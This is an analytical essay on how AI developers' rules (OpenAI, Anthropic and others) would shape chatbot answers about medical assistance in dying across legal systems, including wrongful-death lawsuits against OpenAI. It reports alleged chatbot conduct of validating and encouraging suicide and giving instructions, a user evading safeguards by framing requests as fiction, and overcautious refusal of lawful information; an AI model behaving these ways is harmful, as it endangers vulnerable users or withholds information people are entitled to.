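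In the document's rule on objectivity, OpenAI uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as its example of a moral question on which the assistant should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. By contrast, the same rule says the assistant should clearly state that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI accepts that this approach may be controversial, since the assistant will stay neutral about things some people find morally wrong.

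A business building on the model can change this default neutrality. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot instructed to argue against affirmative action, whose users may not know about the instruction. A group campaigning for or against assisted dying could presumably instruct a chatbot to argue its side. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that would stop users from forming an informed opinion.

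OpenAI's root-level rule on self-harm says the assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm". The assistant should also make clear that the user is not alone, and urge anyone in imminent danger to seek help immediately. The rule can apply even if the user doesn't mention suicide. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item. OpenAI says the assistant should express concern and suggest a helpline instead of naming a shop.

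When a student asks whether euthanasia should be legal, only the neutrality rule applies. If someone instead writes, "I can't go on. Should euthanasia be legal?", the self-harm rule also applies, and it ranks higher. But a higher rule overrides a lower one only where the two conflict, and here the assistant can respond to the first sentence with concern and still give a short, neutral account of the debate. If it judged that describing the debate would push this person towards suicide, it would follow the self-harm rule and postpone that account.

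OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Refusing is the safe choice for most dangerous requests, but it can harm a patient with advanced ALS who wants to know whom to call and may soon lose the ability to type.

### Does an application count as self-harm?

These levels determine which rule takes precedence, but not whether explaining how to apply for MAID counts as enabling self-harm. The self-harm rule contains no definition that settles this.

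There is a reasonable case that it does. A successful application ends in the applicant's death, and the rule refers to risks to the user's life as well as their safety. In Oregon and Switzerland, the person also carries out the final act. A separate root rule bars detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, and numbered instructions for requesting MAID are detailed, actionable steps. A model given these rules and no other information about OpenAI's intentions might refuse.

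Other parts of the document favour answering. OpenAI says it reserves root rules for cases where it thinks them necessary, which is a reason not to stretch one to cover a regulated medical service. It also forbids the assistant from steering users, including by concealing relevant facts. The document's closest example concerns a user who types "legal insider trading". The good reply explains when company insiders may lawfully trade their own shares, and the bad one refuses because insider trading is a crime. A reply that treats a request for a lawful assisted death as a suicide threat similarly misses the lawful meaning of alarming words.

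The example doesn't settle the matter, because "How do I get MAID?" might be a request for something illicit and might also signal suicide, and OpenAI wants its models to handle these two ambiguities differently. The assistant should usually assume the best and help when a request might be illicit, but it should assume danger and respond to that when a message might signal suicide and the context points strongly to a real risk.

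The case for answering the woman in Toronto is much stronger, because nothing in her message suggests a crisis apart from the request itself. The self-harm rule almost exactly fits the message from the user who is tired of living and gives no illness or location. A model that follows the document well would therefore treat the two users differently, but the self-harm rule doesn't specify where to draw the line for cases in between.

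OpenAI doesn't want its models to give only a referral, even when someone does seem suicidal. In one of its examples, a user in the United States says they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks down a reply in which the assistant first says it is not a therapist and then gives a lifeline number. It also marks down one in which the assistant says it would rather talk about something else. The preferred reply acknowledges how the person feels before giving the number. The assistant should also never change the subject or end the conversation. The answer the woman in Toronto got was kinder than the replies OpenAI rejects, but it still changed the subject.

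### Crime, local law and advice

OpenAI's root-level rules bar the assistant from helping a user who has indicated an illicit intention, even with information it would give in another context. The assistant may still provide neutral facts about the law and the possible consequences. The man in Manchester can ask what Swiss associations require, since he commits no offence by travelling. His wife can ask whether booking the flights would be a crime. If she then said she knew it was and wanted the assistant to book them anyway, the assistant would have to refuse.

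Under this part of the document, the assistant should also never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. It could ask the wife where she lives to describe the right law, but it should not ask whether she really means to go through with it and make its answer depend on her reply.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a system-level rule that its models should follow applicable law, which may depend on where the user and the business are. If a law requires the assistant to omit something the Model Spec would otherwise allow, each affected reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. This might matter in Australia, which restricts phone and internet communication about suicide. If ChatGPT withheld part of an answer about voluntary assisted dying for legal reasons, it would have to tell the user.

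OpenAI also promises that localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products won't override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. This allows restricting answers by location when a law requires it, but leaves less room for giving users in Manchester a vaguer answer than users in Toronto simply because a company is nervous about the subject in Britain.

OpenAI's developer-level rule on professional advice applies to questions about eligibility. On medical and legal matters, OpenAI wants the assistant to give information with a short disclaimer and leave the definitive judgement to a licensed professional. The assistant could tell the woman in Toronto that Canadian law requires an advanced state of decline and explain who assesses that, but it shouldn't tell her that she qualifies. OpenAI's investment example shows that a disclaimer alone is a poor answer,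 because the assistant should also help the user think the decision through.

It is harder to tell which rule covers a user who asks "Should I?" OpenAI's nearest example is a user who asks whether to break up with a partner. In the good reply, the assistant says that only the user can decide and asks what has changed. In the bad reply, it says yes. An assistant that told a dying person the choice was theirs and asked what was worrying them would follow this example. But a person can recover from a bad break-up and not from an assisted death, and the self-harm rule would apply throughout the conversation.

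Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have less freedom here than on most subjects. Suppose an Ontario hospital created a chatbot to explain MAID. The hospital could change the tone, drop the standard disclaimers, and tell the model that every user is a patient asking about a legal service. That context would probably help, but the hospital couldn't switch off the self-harm rule. If the model had learned to treat any help with an application as enabling self-harm, the hospital would have no formal way to overrule it.

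### Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on judgement and less on ranked rules. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains the company's values at length and asks the model to weigh them in each case. A short list of absolute prohibitions covers subjects such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not suicide.

Under the constitution, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It should also consider whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. MAID is legal in Canada, and the woman in Toronto is asking on her own behalf, so both considerations support giving her a full answer.

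The passage gives less clear guidance than it first appears to. People who do dangerous things, such as climbing mountains, normally expect to survive, whereas people who choose an assisted death intend to die. Depression may also impair a person's capacity to give meaningful consent. Under the constitution, Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing and consider how vulnerable they may be. These considerations would matter more for the 27-year-old in Utrecht than for the woman in Toronto.

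Under the constitution, Claude should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would work best across the whole group. People who write that they have ALS, live in Toronto and want to know how to apply for MAID are mostly patients, with perhaps some relatives and students. People who write "I'm tired of living. How do I get MAID?" would include many more in immediate danger, along with some who are terminally ill and put it bluntly. Claude therefore has a reason to answer the two messages differently without having to work out which kind of person sent either one.

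Businesses can adjust how Claude behaves, and good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a franker answer. Whatever a business says, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. This requirement resembles OpenAI's self-harm rule but is narrower, because it does not by itself require Claude to leave anything out.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits using Claude to facilitate, promote or glamorise suicide or self-harm. "Facilitate" leaves the same uncertainty as OpenAI's "enable". Businesses that use Claude to give consumers medical or legal guidance must also tell them that AI is involved and have a qualified professional review the output. A public tool that told Canadians whether they were likely to qualify for MAID would therefore probably need a clinician to check its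 answers.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Other large developers' rules on self-harm are shorter and leave more to interpretation. In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app ruled out instructions for suicide and self-harm, and its general policy on generative AI barred users from producing content that facilitates self-harm. xAI's acceptable use policy for its Grok models prohibited critically harming human life, including the user's own.

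The difference between "instructions" and "facilitates" matters for assisted dying. Giving someone the phone number of Ontario's care coordination service and explaining the two assessments is not giving instructions for suicide in any ordinary sense, but it could be said to facilitate a death. A company could therefore defend either answering or refusing, depending on which sentence in its own rules it relied on.

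Several developers sell or give away classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard has a category for replies that enable, encourage or endorse suicide or self-injury. Microsoft's filter for Azure cloud customers rates self-harm content by severity and lets each customer choose the level at which to block it, so a hospital and a homework app using the same filter could give quite different answers to the same question. Mistral's moderation tool scores self-harm, health advice and legal advice separately, and a good answer about MAID might register on all three.

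DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have also released models that anyone can download. A person who runs one on their own computer gets whatever the model learned in training and controls the system prompt. The model comes without a banner, age prediction or human reviewer unless somebody adds them.

### The five cases under these rules

These shorter rules are too general to distinguish between the five users, so the comparison below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Each entry is an inference from general rules about self-harm, autonomy, law and advice. It describes what a model would do if it followed those rules sensibly, which real models don't always do.

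The two companies' rules work differently but lead to similar answers in most of the cases. They differ most in their risks. With OpenAI's rules, the main risk is that a model applies the self-harm rule too widely, because nothing at a lower level can correct it. Anthropic's rules depend more on the model's judgement, so similar users might get different answers, and a model that gave too much weight to a user's autonomy could tell someone in a crisis more than it should.

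The case of the man in Texas shows a limitation of both companies' rules. Neither company has much reason to withhold the answer to his question, but a rule that tells the assistant to respond to signs of danger will help him after he gets the bad news only if he shows those signs.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A: Toronto, ALS | Explain the application steps and say that clinicians decide who qualifies. A broad reading of the self-harm rule would lead to a helpline instead. | Explain the steps. The procedure is legal and the choice is hers. |
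| B: Manchester, Parkinson's disease | Explain Swiss and English law. Refuse practical help to a relative who says they intend to break the law. | Explain both laws. His own travel is legal, but the legal risk to his family counts as a possible harm to others. |
| C: Utrecht, depression | Respond supportively and offer a Dutch helpline if there are signs of risk. Describe the Dutch criteria neutrally and leave the assessment to doctors. | Describe the criteria with more attention to vulnerability, and encourage a conversation with the treating doctor. |
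| D: Texas, chronic pain | Say that chronic pain alone doesn't qualify in Oregon. Offer information about pain care, and respond to any sign of danger. | Give the same honest answer, with attention to how he takes it. |
| E: No location, "tired of living" | Respond to the possible crisis first. Any account of MAID comes later and stays general. | Choose a reply that suits everyone who might write this, which probably means asking about safety before explaining anything else. |

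## The view that suicide prevention should govern the answer in every country

Supporters of this view want an assistant to treat any question about obtaining an assisted death as a possible suicidal crisis, whether the user is in Toronto or Texas. The assistant would respond to the person's distress, offer a helpline, and leave eligibility criteria and procedural information to clinicians and official services. On this view, local law doesn't change the answer, because a law such as Canada's lets a doctor or nurse practitioner act after assessing a patient, and an assistant hasn't made that assessment.

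### What an assistant cannot know

A typed message leaves out most of what a clinician learns in an assessment. Jitendra Nagpal, a psychiatrist in Delhi, says in Rashid's *AI Chatbots Are Becoming The First Step For Health Advice* (2026) that a doctor reads distress in a patient's face and demeanour, and that AI will miss these signs. An assistant also cannot tell whether a relative is in the room or is typing the messages. Dutch review committees worry about a relative's influence even when an independent doctor is present to notice it.

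People also hide suicidal thoughts. Speaking of Suicide cites a study of suicide deaths in which half the people had said in their final week that they had no such thoughts. Some may have been telling the truth at the time. Even so, a calm message that gives a diagnosis and a city is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and researchers still need to find out how well text can distinguish a considered request from a crisis. Clinicians miss the signs too. About 10% of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional in the previous week. Supporters can therefore claim only that a clinician has more information than a chatbot and can see the patient again.

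Suicidal wishes often pass. Follow-up studies generally find that about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Most of those people were not terminally ill, so the finding is more relevant to a user who is tired of living than to one with advanced ALS, but an assistant may not know which kind of user it is answering.

Supporters add that eligible patients lose little, because they have to see a doctor or nurse practitioner anyway before a lawful assisted death in Canada, Switzerland, Oregon or the Netherlands. A patient who gets a referral can still phone a clinic the next day, and supporters think this delay is justified because death is irreversible.

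One objection is that explaining MAID doesn't give anyone access to it, because assessors must first approve the application and should turn away a person in an acute crisis. Supporters worry about harm before any assessment. A sympathetic, fluent explanation might suggest to someone in despair that other people would find their death reasonable. It might also raise the person's hopes of an assisted death, leaving them worse off if the assessors refuse. Both effects are plausible, though research on suicide contagion has mostly studied published stories, not private answers.

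### Unequal costs of error

The argument can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain message are in a suicidal crisis. Let *r* be the added risk that a full answer, compared with a referral, leads one of them to die. Let *D* be the cost of such a death and *d* the cost of a needless referral to somebody who was not in crisis. The expected cost per message is then:

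- full answer: *p* × *r* × *D*
- referral: (1 − *p*) × *d*

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to apply for an assisted death, and 50 of them are in crisis. A full answer adds a 1 in 500 risk of death for each of the 50, and a death is 50,000 times as bad as a needless referral. Answering everyone in full adds an expected 0.1 deaths, which is as bad as 5,000 needless referrals. Referring everyone leads to only 950 needless referrals, so it does less than a fifth as much harm, even though 95% of the people referred are not in crisis.

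Supporters can therefore accept that most people who ask about MAID are not suicidal and still prefer the referral.

However, the result depends heavily on the inputs. If only 10 of the thousand were in crisis, the two policies would do almost the same harm (1,000 units against 990), and with fewer than that, answering would do less. The result also reverses if a needless referral is, on average, a little over five times as harmful as the example assumes. That could happen if referrals took weeks from some patients who had little time left. The value of *r* is the hardest to estimate and could be negative. If Stacey Freedenthal of Speaking of Suicide is right that refusing to discuss the subject encourages secrecy, some people in crisis would be safer with a fuller conversation.

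### Who holds the view

Some people who hold this view, or a similar one, object only to chatbots being involved in assisted dying. Others oppose assisted dying itself.

Speaking of Suicide quotes Allen Frances, an American psychiatrist, as saying that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients" because their tendency to validate can turn impulses into action. His objection is to chatbots, so a supporter of legal MAID could agree with him. Freedenthal is less restrictive. She would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided that its developer can train it not to enable or encourage suicide. But she says a chatbot must never confirm a person's belief that life isn't worth living, and a careless answer about eligibility could come close to that.

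Suicide-prevention organisations support part of the view. The crisis-first reply comes from their guidelines, but Samaritans takes no position on assisted dying, and the Australian organisations that signed the 2023 statement on terminology object to treating it as suicide. An assistant that gave every Australian who asked about voluntary assisted dying only a crisis line would be confusing the two in the way those organisations object to.

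Many disability-rights groups reject the line between assisted dying and suicide. Not Dead Yet, founded in the United States in 1996, argues that society offers suicide prevention to healthy people who say they want to die but offers disabled people help with dying. The UN disability committee criticized Canada's Track 2 on similar grounds. These groups were arguing about doctors and legislators, but their argument applies readily to chatbots. On this view, the woman in Toronto is far from the easiest of the five cases, because an assistant that would have offered her a crisis line before she mentioned ALS, but offers her an application form afterwards, has treated her diagnosis as a reason to stop trying to keep her alive.

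The Euthanasia Prevention Coalition, a campaign group based in Canada, opposes assisted dying everywhere. Its executive director, Schadenberg, responded to the first wave of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT accused of "acting" like a suicide coach* (2025). He writes that ChatGPT was programmed to act much like "the assisted suicide lobby", which he accuses of encouraging people to die when they are at a low point. He offers no evidence that anyone programmed it that way. The article doesn't propose a rule for questions about medical assistance in dying, but it ends with crisis line numbers for several countries.

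People who only want chatbots kept out of the matter and people who think MAID is wrong would agree on the first sentence of a reply but disagree about the second. The first group can accept "Your doctor can explain how MAID works", or even the phone number of an official MAID service. The second group may see giving out that number as helping with a killing.

### The wrongful-death lawsuits

Lawsuits have given this view much of its force since August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the Raines allege that GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it gave him specific instructions. *Objection*, Orlins's commentary on the case, reports that,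 according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, while the conversations continued.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company points out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide and says Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got round the safeguards by claiming to be developing a fictional character. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act.

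If OpenAI's count is correct, more than 100 referrals were not enough to protect him. Supporters of the prevention view can argue that a helpline does little good when the assistant then provides everything else. Critics can reply that the same count is a reason to doubt referrals, and one disputed case can't settle the disagreement.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Four concern deaths, and three were brought by people who survived.

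| Suit | Person concerned | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23, who died | ChatGPT glorified suicide in a four-hour exchange and mentioned a hotline once |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17, who died | He turned to ChatGPT for help, and it advised him on ending his life |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26, who died | ChatGPT encouraged him to act on a suicide plan |
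| Fox | Joseph Ceccanti, 48, who died | ChatGPT drew him into depression and psychotic delusions |
| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | ChatGPT caused delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | ChatGPT caused delusions |

When the suits appeared, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support. Besides damages, the plaintiffs want changes to the product, including automatically ending a conversation when a user discusses self-harm or suicide methods and alerting an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If such safeguards couldn't recognise a question about MAID, they might cut off the woman in Toronto and alert her family.

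The plaintiffs rely mainly on product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that the Raines call ChatGPT a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The families in the four fatal cases from November also cite section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. That section exempts anyone who complies with the state's assisted-dying law, so it already distinguishes assisted dying from aiding a suicide. It doesn't specify how a court should treat a chatbot that explains another country's law.

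All eight suits are now part of one proceeding in San Francisco. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated them with four others and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines had opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, as of 18 October, lawyers expected four newly filed suits to join the proceeding. No verdict or settlement in any of the original eight was publicly known by then, so the claims remain allegations.

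The plaintiffs mention no terminal illness and no request for a lawful assisted death in their own summaries of the eight cases. They describe a model that validated and encouraged people, often over weeks or months, which is quite different from explaining once how Canadian assessors work. The lawsuits are good evidence that an assistant can fail badly with a person in crisis, but almost no evidence about what happens when a patient asks for an application form.

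A slightly closer case came later, when the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT led him over three months from the Stoic writings of Marcus Aurelius to nihilism, and presented suicide in a harmful way. Supporters of the prevention view could cite the case as a warning that even abstract discussion of whether life is worth living carries some risk. But 23 days before he died, Mathias also asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, a question any competent safeguard should have caught.

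Developers face pressure from governments too. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix list failing to discourage suicide among the harms the states describe. A company lawyer might reasonably worry that this covers any neutral answer on MAID, since a neutral answer doesn't discourage it. Supporters of the prevention view can also draw on OpenAI's own legal position. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November the company told a federal court it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats. Supporters can ask why an assistant without a therapist's duties should handle a conversation that the law entrusts to clinicians.

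### The five cases

Under a strict version of the view, the assistant would give the reply that the woman in Toronto received, which offered sympathy and a crisis line. Under a milder version, it would add that her doctor or nurse practitioner can tell her about MAID. The assistant would not explain Track 1 or the two assessments under either version.

Under this view, the assistant would give the man in Manchester Samaritans' number and suggest that he talk to his GP or Parkinson's nurse. It wouldn't describe what Swiss associations require. Supporters could still let it warn him that a relative who helps him travel may be committing a crime, because that warning protects people without encouraging anyone to die.

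The view is more persuasive in the case of the 27-year-old in Utrecht, because depression can produce the wish to die. The assistant would offer a Dutch helpline and encourage the user to tell their psychiatrist about the wish, including the thought of euthanasia. But this user has probably seen the number many times and might take it as a sign that the assistant has stopped listening.

The man in Texas doesn't qualify under Oregon's criteria, so he loses no lawful option there if the assistant doesn't describe them. The assistant would instead ask about his pain, suggest specialist care and mention 988. But he will probably look up the answer elsewhere, and nobody may be asking how he is when he learns that Oregon would turn him down.

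This view is designed for the user who is tired of living. The assistant would ask directly about suicide, offer a helpline and say nothing about how to get MAID. Supporters of the other views would also want it to begin with the user's safety, and would disagree here only about whether it should then say anything about MAID.

### Is a referral enough?

Critics object that an assistant following this view treats a patient who is using a lawful medical service as a patient in crisis, and withholds facts that health ministries publish. Health Canada publishes the eligibility criteria on a public website, where people can read them without speaking to a counsellor. If the woman in Toronto can find them with an ordinary search, an assistant that refuses to repeat them does little to protect her, and she may reasonably conclude that it is treating her request as a sign of crisis.

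Supporters answer that a chatbot, unlike a web page, can act like a friend, praise a decision and keep a lonely person talking until four in the morning, which is roughly what the Shamblin family says ChatGPT did. They also argue that a referral to the official service is enough, so nothing important is withheld. Staff at Ontario's care coordination service, for example, can explain the process, answer questions and notice if something is wrong.

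That is a fair answer for the woman in Toronto, as long as the assistant gives her the number. But she was mostly asking whom to contact, so an assistant that names the service has already given her procedural information. The remaining disagreement is over whether to add a few sentences about assessments and waiting periods.

The reply creates a harder problem for the view as a whole. If the assistant gives everyone the number of the MAID service, the user who is tired of living gets it too. If it gives the number only to people who seem to be making a considered request, it has to tell them apart from people in crisis, which supporters say it can't do. Supporters can avoid this dilemma by having the assistant send everyone to a doctor, since both users could suitably see one. This is probably the most consistent form of the view, but it relies on the patient having a doctor willing to discuss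 assisted dying. Millions of Canadians have no regular doctor, and in the Netherlands any doctor may refuse a euthanasia request.

In Manchester, the assistant has no official service to name. Under 2013 guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, doctors should listen to a patient who raises assisted suicide but limit their advice to the criminal law and lawful options such as palliative care. A man who followed the assistant's referral to his GP would get a sympathetic hearing but wouldn't find out what the Swiss associations require.

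## The view that the answer should follow the law where the user lives

Supporters of this view want an assistant to observe much the same limits as a local doctor, which are tighter in Manchester than in Toronto. Where assisted dying is lawful, the assistant would give full procedural information. Where it is a crime, the assistant would give only general information, such as what the local law forbids, the fact that some other countries allow it, and where to find palliative care or a crisis line. The assistant would need to know where the user lives, which it often may not.

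Supporters of this view argue that each society has settled the matter by its own procedure and that a foreign company should not overrule it. This democratic argument would apply even if no court could reach the company. Supporters also argue that a company might be prosecuted or fined if its product helps somebody arrange a death in a country that bans assisted dying. This legal argument applies only as far as the law restricts what the product may tell people, and the law restricts less than many people assume.

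### The democratic ground

Oregon's voters approved the Death with Dignity Act by 51% to 49% in 1994, and three years later 60% voted against repealing it. In 2011, voters in the canton of Zürich rejected both a ban on assisted suicide and a proposal to limit it to local residents. Canadian MPs voted 225 to 89 in November 2026 to send Bill C-41 to committee, with nearly 40 Conservatives in favour, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Assisted suicide remains a crime in England and Wales because MPs voted 286 to 270 against a bill for terminally ill adults on 11 September 2026, as Western Standard's *‘My days may be numbered’* reports.

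A few companies, most of them American, write the rules for assistants used in all these places. Voters cannot remove those companies if their assistants answer every Canadian's question about MAID by giving a crisis line, or start recommending Swiss associations to people in England. Supporters therefore think the prevention view has the same fault as promoting assisted dying everywhere, because in both cases a company imposes one moral position on countries that have chosen differently.

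Some of these decisions are not firmly settled. The House of Commons backed an assisted dying bill, then voted the other way fifteen months later. In Canada, the MP who chaired the committee on MAID wanted separate votes on mental illness and advance requests, because some of his colleagues supported only one of the two changes. Courts have also driven much of the change in the law. Canada's Parliament legalised MAID after the Supreme Court struck down the total ban in 2015. Supporters of this view can accept all this, because they want an assistant to respect whatever law is in force and to change its answer when the law changes.

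A more serious difficulty is that a society can regulate a service separately from talk about that service. Until 2022, German doctors could perform abortions without punishment under certain conditions, but the criminal code barred them from advertising that they did so, and courts applied the ban even to plain information on a doctor's website. In England, it is a crime to encourage or assist a suicide, but Parliament has never made it a crime to describe Swiss law on assisted dying, and British newspapers do so regularly. A developer that hid the Swiss rules from English users therefore could not claim to be carrying out a decision of Parliament.

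### Why deference isn't relativism

The democratic ground can sound like moral relativism, as if its supporters believed that euthanasia was right in Utrecht and wrong in Manchester. They don't have to believe this. Three different claims are involved:

- **Descriptive relativism** is the claim that societies hold different moral beliefs.
- **Metaethical relativism** is the claim that moral truth itself varies by culture, so that "euthanasia is wrong" could be true in England and false in the Netherlands.
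- **Deference to legitimate law** is the claim that people and companies should ordinarily respect a decision that a society has reached by fair procedures, even if they think the decision is mistaken.

Differing laws support only descriptive relativism, the claim that moral beliefs differ between societies. They are imperfect evidence even for that, because legislators can vote the same way for different reasons. During the English debate in September, the former prime minister Theresa May opposed the bill because she believes that suicide is wrong. Ashley Dalton, an MP with metastatic breast cancer, opposed it because she thought it was bad law. A legislator could share every moral belief of the bill's supporters and still vote against it, for instance because she doubted that doctors can tell who has less than six months to live.

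Nothing about moral truth follows from this, since people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. If moral truth followed the law, whether it is wrong to help a severely depressed Canadian to die would depend on whether the Senate passes Bill C-41 before 17 March, which would be odd. Anyone who campaigned to change the law, in either direction, would also be wrong by definition until the law changed.

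Even if relativism were true, it would give a company little reason to defer to local law. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in the 1970s that people often move from "right means right for a given society" to "so nobody should interfere with other societies". But the second claim is meant to apply to everyone, whatever their society believes, and under the first, no moral rule can.

A better argument for deferring to local law starts from disagreement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree in good faith about justice still need common rules, and that voting respects them because it counts each person's judgement equally. Someone who loses the vote can still think the law is wrong, argue against it and try to change it. A developer could therefore let its assistant explain the Dutch due-care criteria, on the ground that Dutch law is for the Dutch to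 decide, even if all its staff thought that euthanasia was objectively wrong and that the Dutch were mistaken about it.

### Encouraging or assisting suicide in England and Wales

Under the *Suicide Act 1961*, a person commits an offence by doing something that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide and is intended to do so. The offender need not know or be able to identify the other person, so a message to strangers can be an offence.

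The requirement of intention protects most ordinary speech. A journalist who reports what Dignitas charges may know that some reader will use the figure, but she intends to inform the public, not to bring about a death. A neutral answer from an assistant looks much the same. An assistant that praised the user's decision and then filled in the application would be harder to defend, although a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at the company had the necessary intention.

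The Online Safety Act 2023 adds duties for companies. It lists encouraging or assisting suicide among its "priority offences", and since 17 March 2025 the services it covers have had to remove such content quickly once they know about it, according to *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material* by Ofcom, which enforces the Act. Under Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, a service should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer both the conduct and the state of mind that make up an offence, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. For bot-generated content, the state of mind that counts under the Act is that of whoever may be assumed to control the bot.

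*Dedicated discussion forums and the Online Safety Act* describes draft guidance in which Ofcom accepted that political discussion of assisted suicide is lawful. But Ofcom also suggested that a service might reasonably infer an intention to assist suicide when someone posts practical instructions for ending one's life in a chat where people are discussing suicidal thoughts. The man in Manchester isn't asking for such instructions, but the user who is tired of living is in a conversation much closer to the one Ofcom described.

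Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the product works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The Act could therefore cover an answer about Swiss law if the model searches the web first, but not the same answer written from memory. In February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app, while continuing to investigate the social network X. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes the decision to this gap in the Act.

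Ofcom acts against foreign services within its reach. It fined a suicide forum £950,000, according to The Christian Institute's *Ofcom hits suicide forum with £950k fine*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the provider was outside the UK and that Ofcom based its findings on content that could amount to unlawful encouragement or assistance, not merely on discussion of suicide.

More chatbots may soon be subject to the same duties. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the government was likely to resist because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets ministers do that. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes powers to impose illegal content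 duties in relation to priority offences. Ministers are likely to use these powers through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Even then, a neutral account of Swiss law would be illegal content only if it met the test for the underlying offence.

### Counselling suicide in Canada

Section 241 of Canada's *Criminal Code* sets a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison for counselling or aiding a suicide, whether or not anyone dies. Doctors and nurse practitioners who provide medical assistance in dying (MAID) are exempt from the ban on aiding but not from the ban on counselling, so a clinician who persuaded a patient to choose MAID could still be committing a crime.

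Parliament anticipated that this might make clinicians afraid to mention MAID. It added a clause "for greater certainty" confirming that no social worker, psychologist, doctor, nurse practitioner or other health professional commits an offence by giving a person information about lawful MAID. WeirFoulds, a Toronto law firm, reads the clause as clarifying the distinction between giving information and counselling.

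An AI assistant is not a health professional, so the clause doesn't expressly protect its developer. But the words "for greater certainty" suggest that Parliament was confirming an existing freedom, and Canada's Supreme Court has defined counselling fairly narrowly. In *R v Hamilton* (2005), a case about material that described how to commit crimes, the court held that counselling means actively inducing or advocating an act, not merely describing it. On that reading, the assistant can safely explain Track 1 to the woman in Toronto but can't safely urge her to apply.

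### Australia and the Carr case

Australia has the sharpest conflict between its laws. In 2005 the federal parliament made it an offence to use a "carriage service" (phone, email, video call or the internet) to counsel or incite suicide or to give instruction on a particular method. National Secular Lobby's *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026) explains that parliament was targeting websites that promoted suicide. The states passed their voluntary assisted dying laws later, and the Northern Territory has now passed one that takes effect in 2028, but the federal offences still make no exception for them.

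Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor who assesses patients under Victoria's scheme, asked the Federal Court to declare that a death under that scheme was not "suicide". He argued that the federal offences exist to protect vulnerable people from pressure, that courts should read a statute's words in their current sense, and that a savings clause in the Criminal Code showed that the federal parliament hadn't meant to limit state laws.

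In the Federal Court of Australia's *Carr v Attorney-General (Cth)* (2023), Justice Abraham rejected all three arguments. The Code doesn't define suicide, so the word has its ordinary meaning, the intentional taking of one's own life. She reasoned that voluntary assisted dying fits that meaning even though society approves of it and regulates it carefully. A savings clause could not preserve a state law that directly contradicts a federal one, because the federal law prevails under section 109 of the constitution. Victoria's law therefore has no effect where it authorises doctors to explain particular methods over a carriage service, though they can still do so in person.

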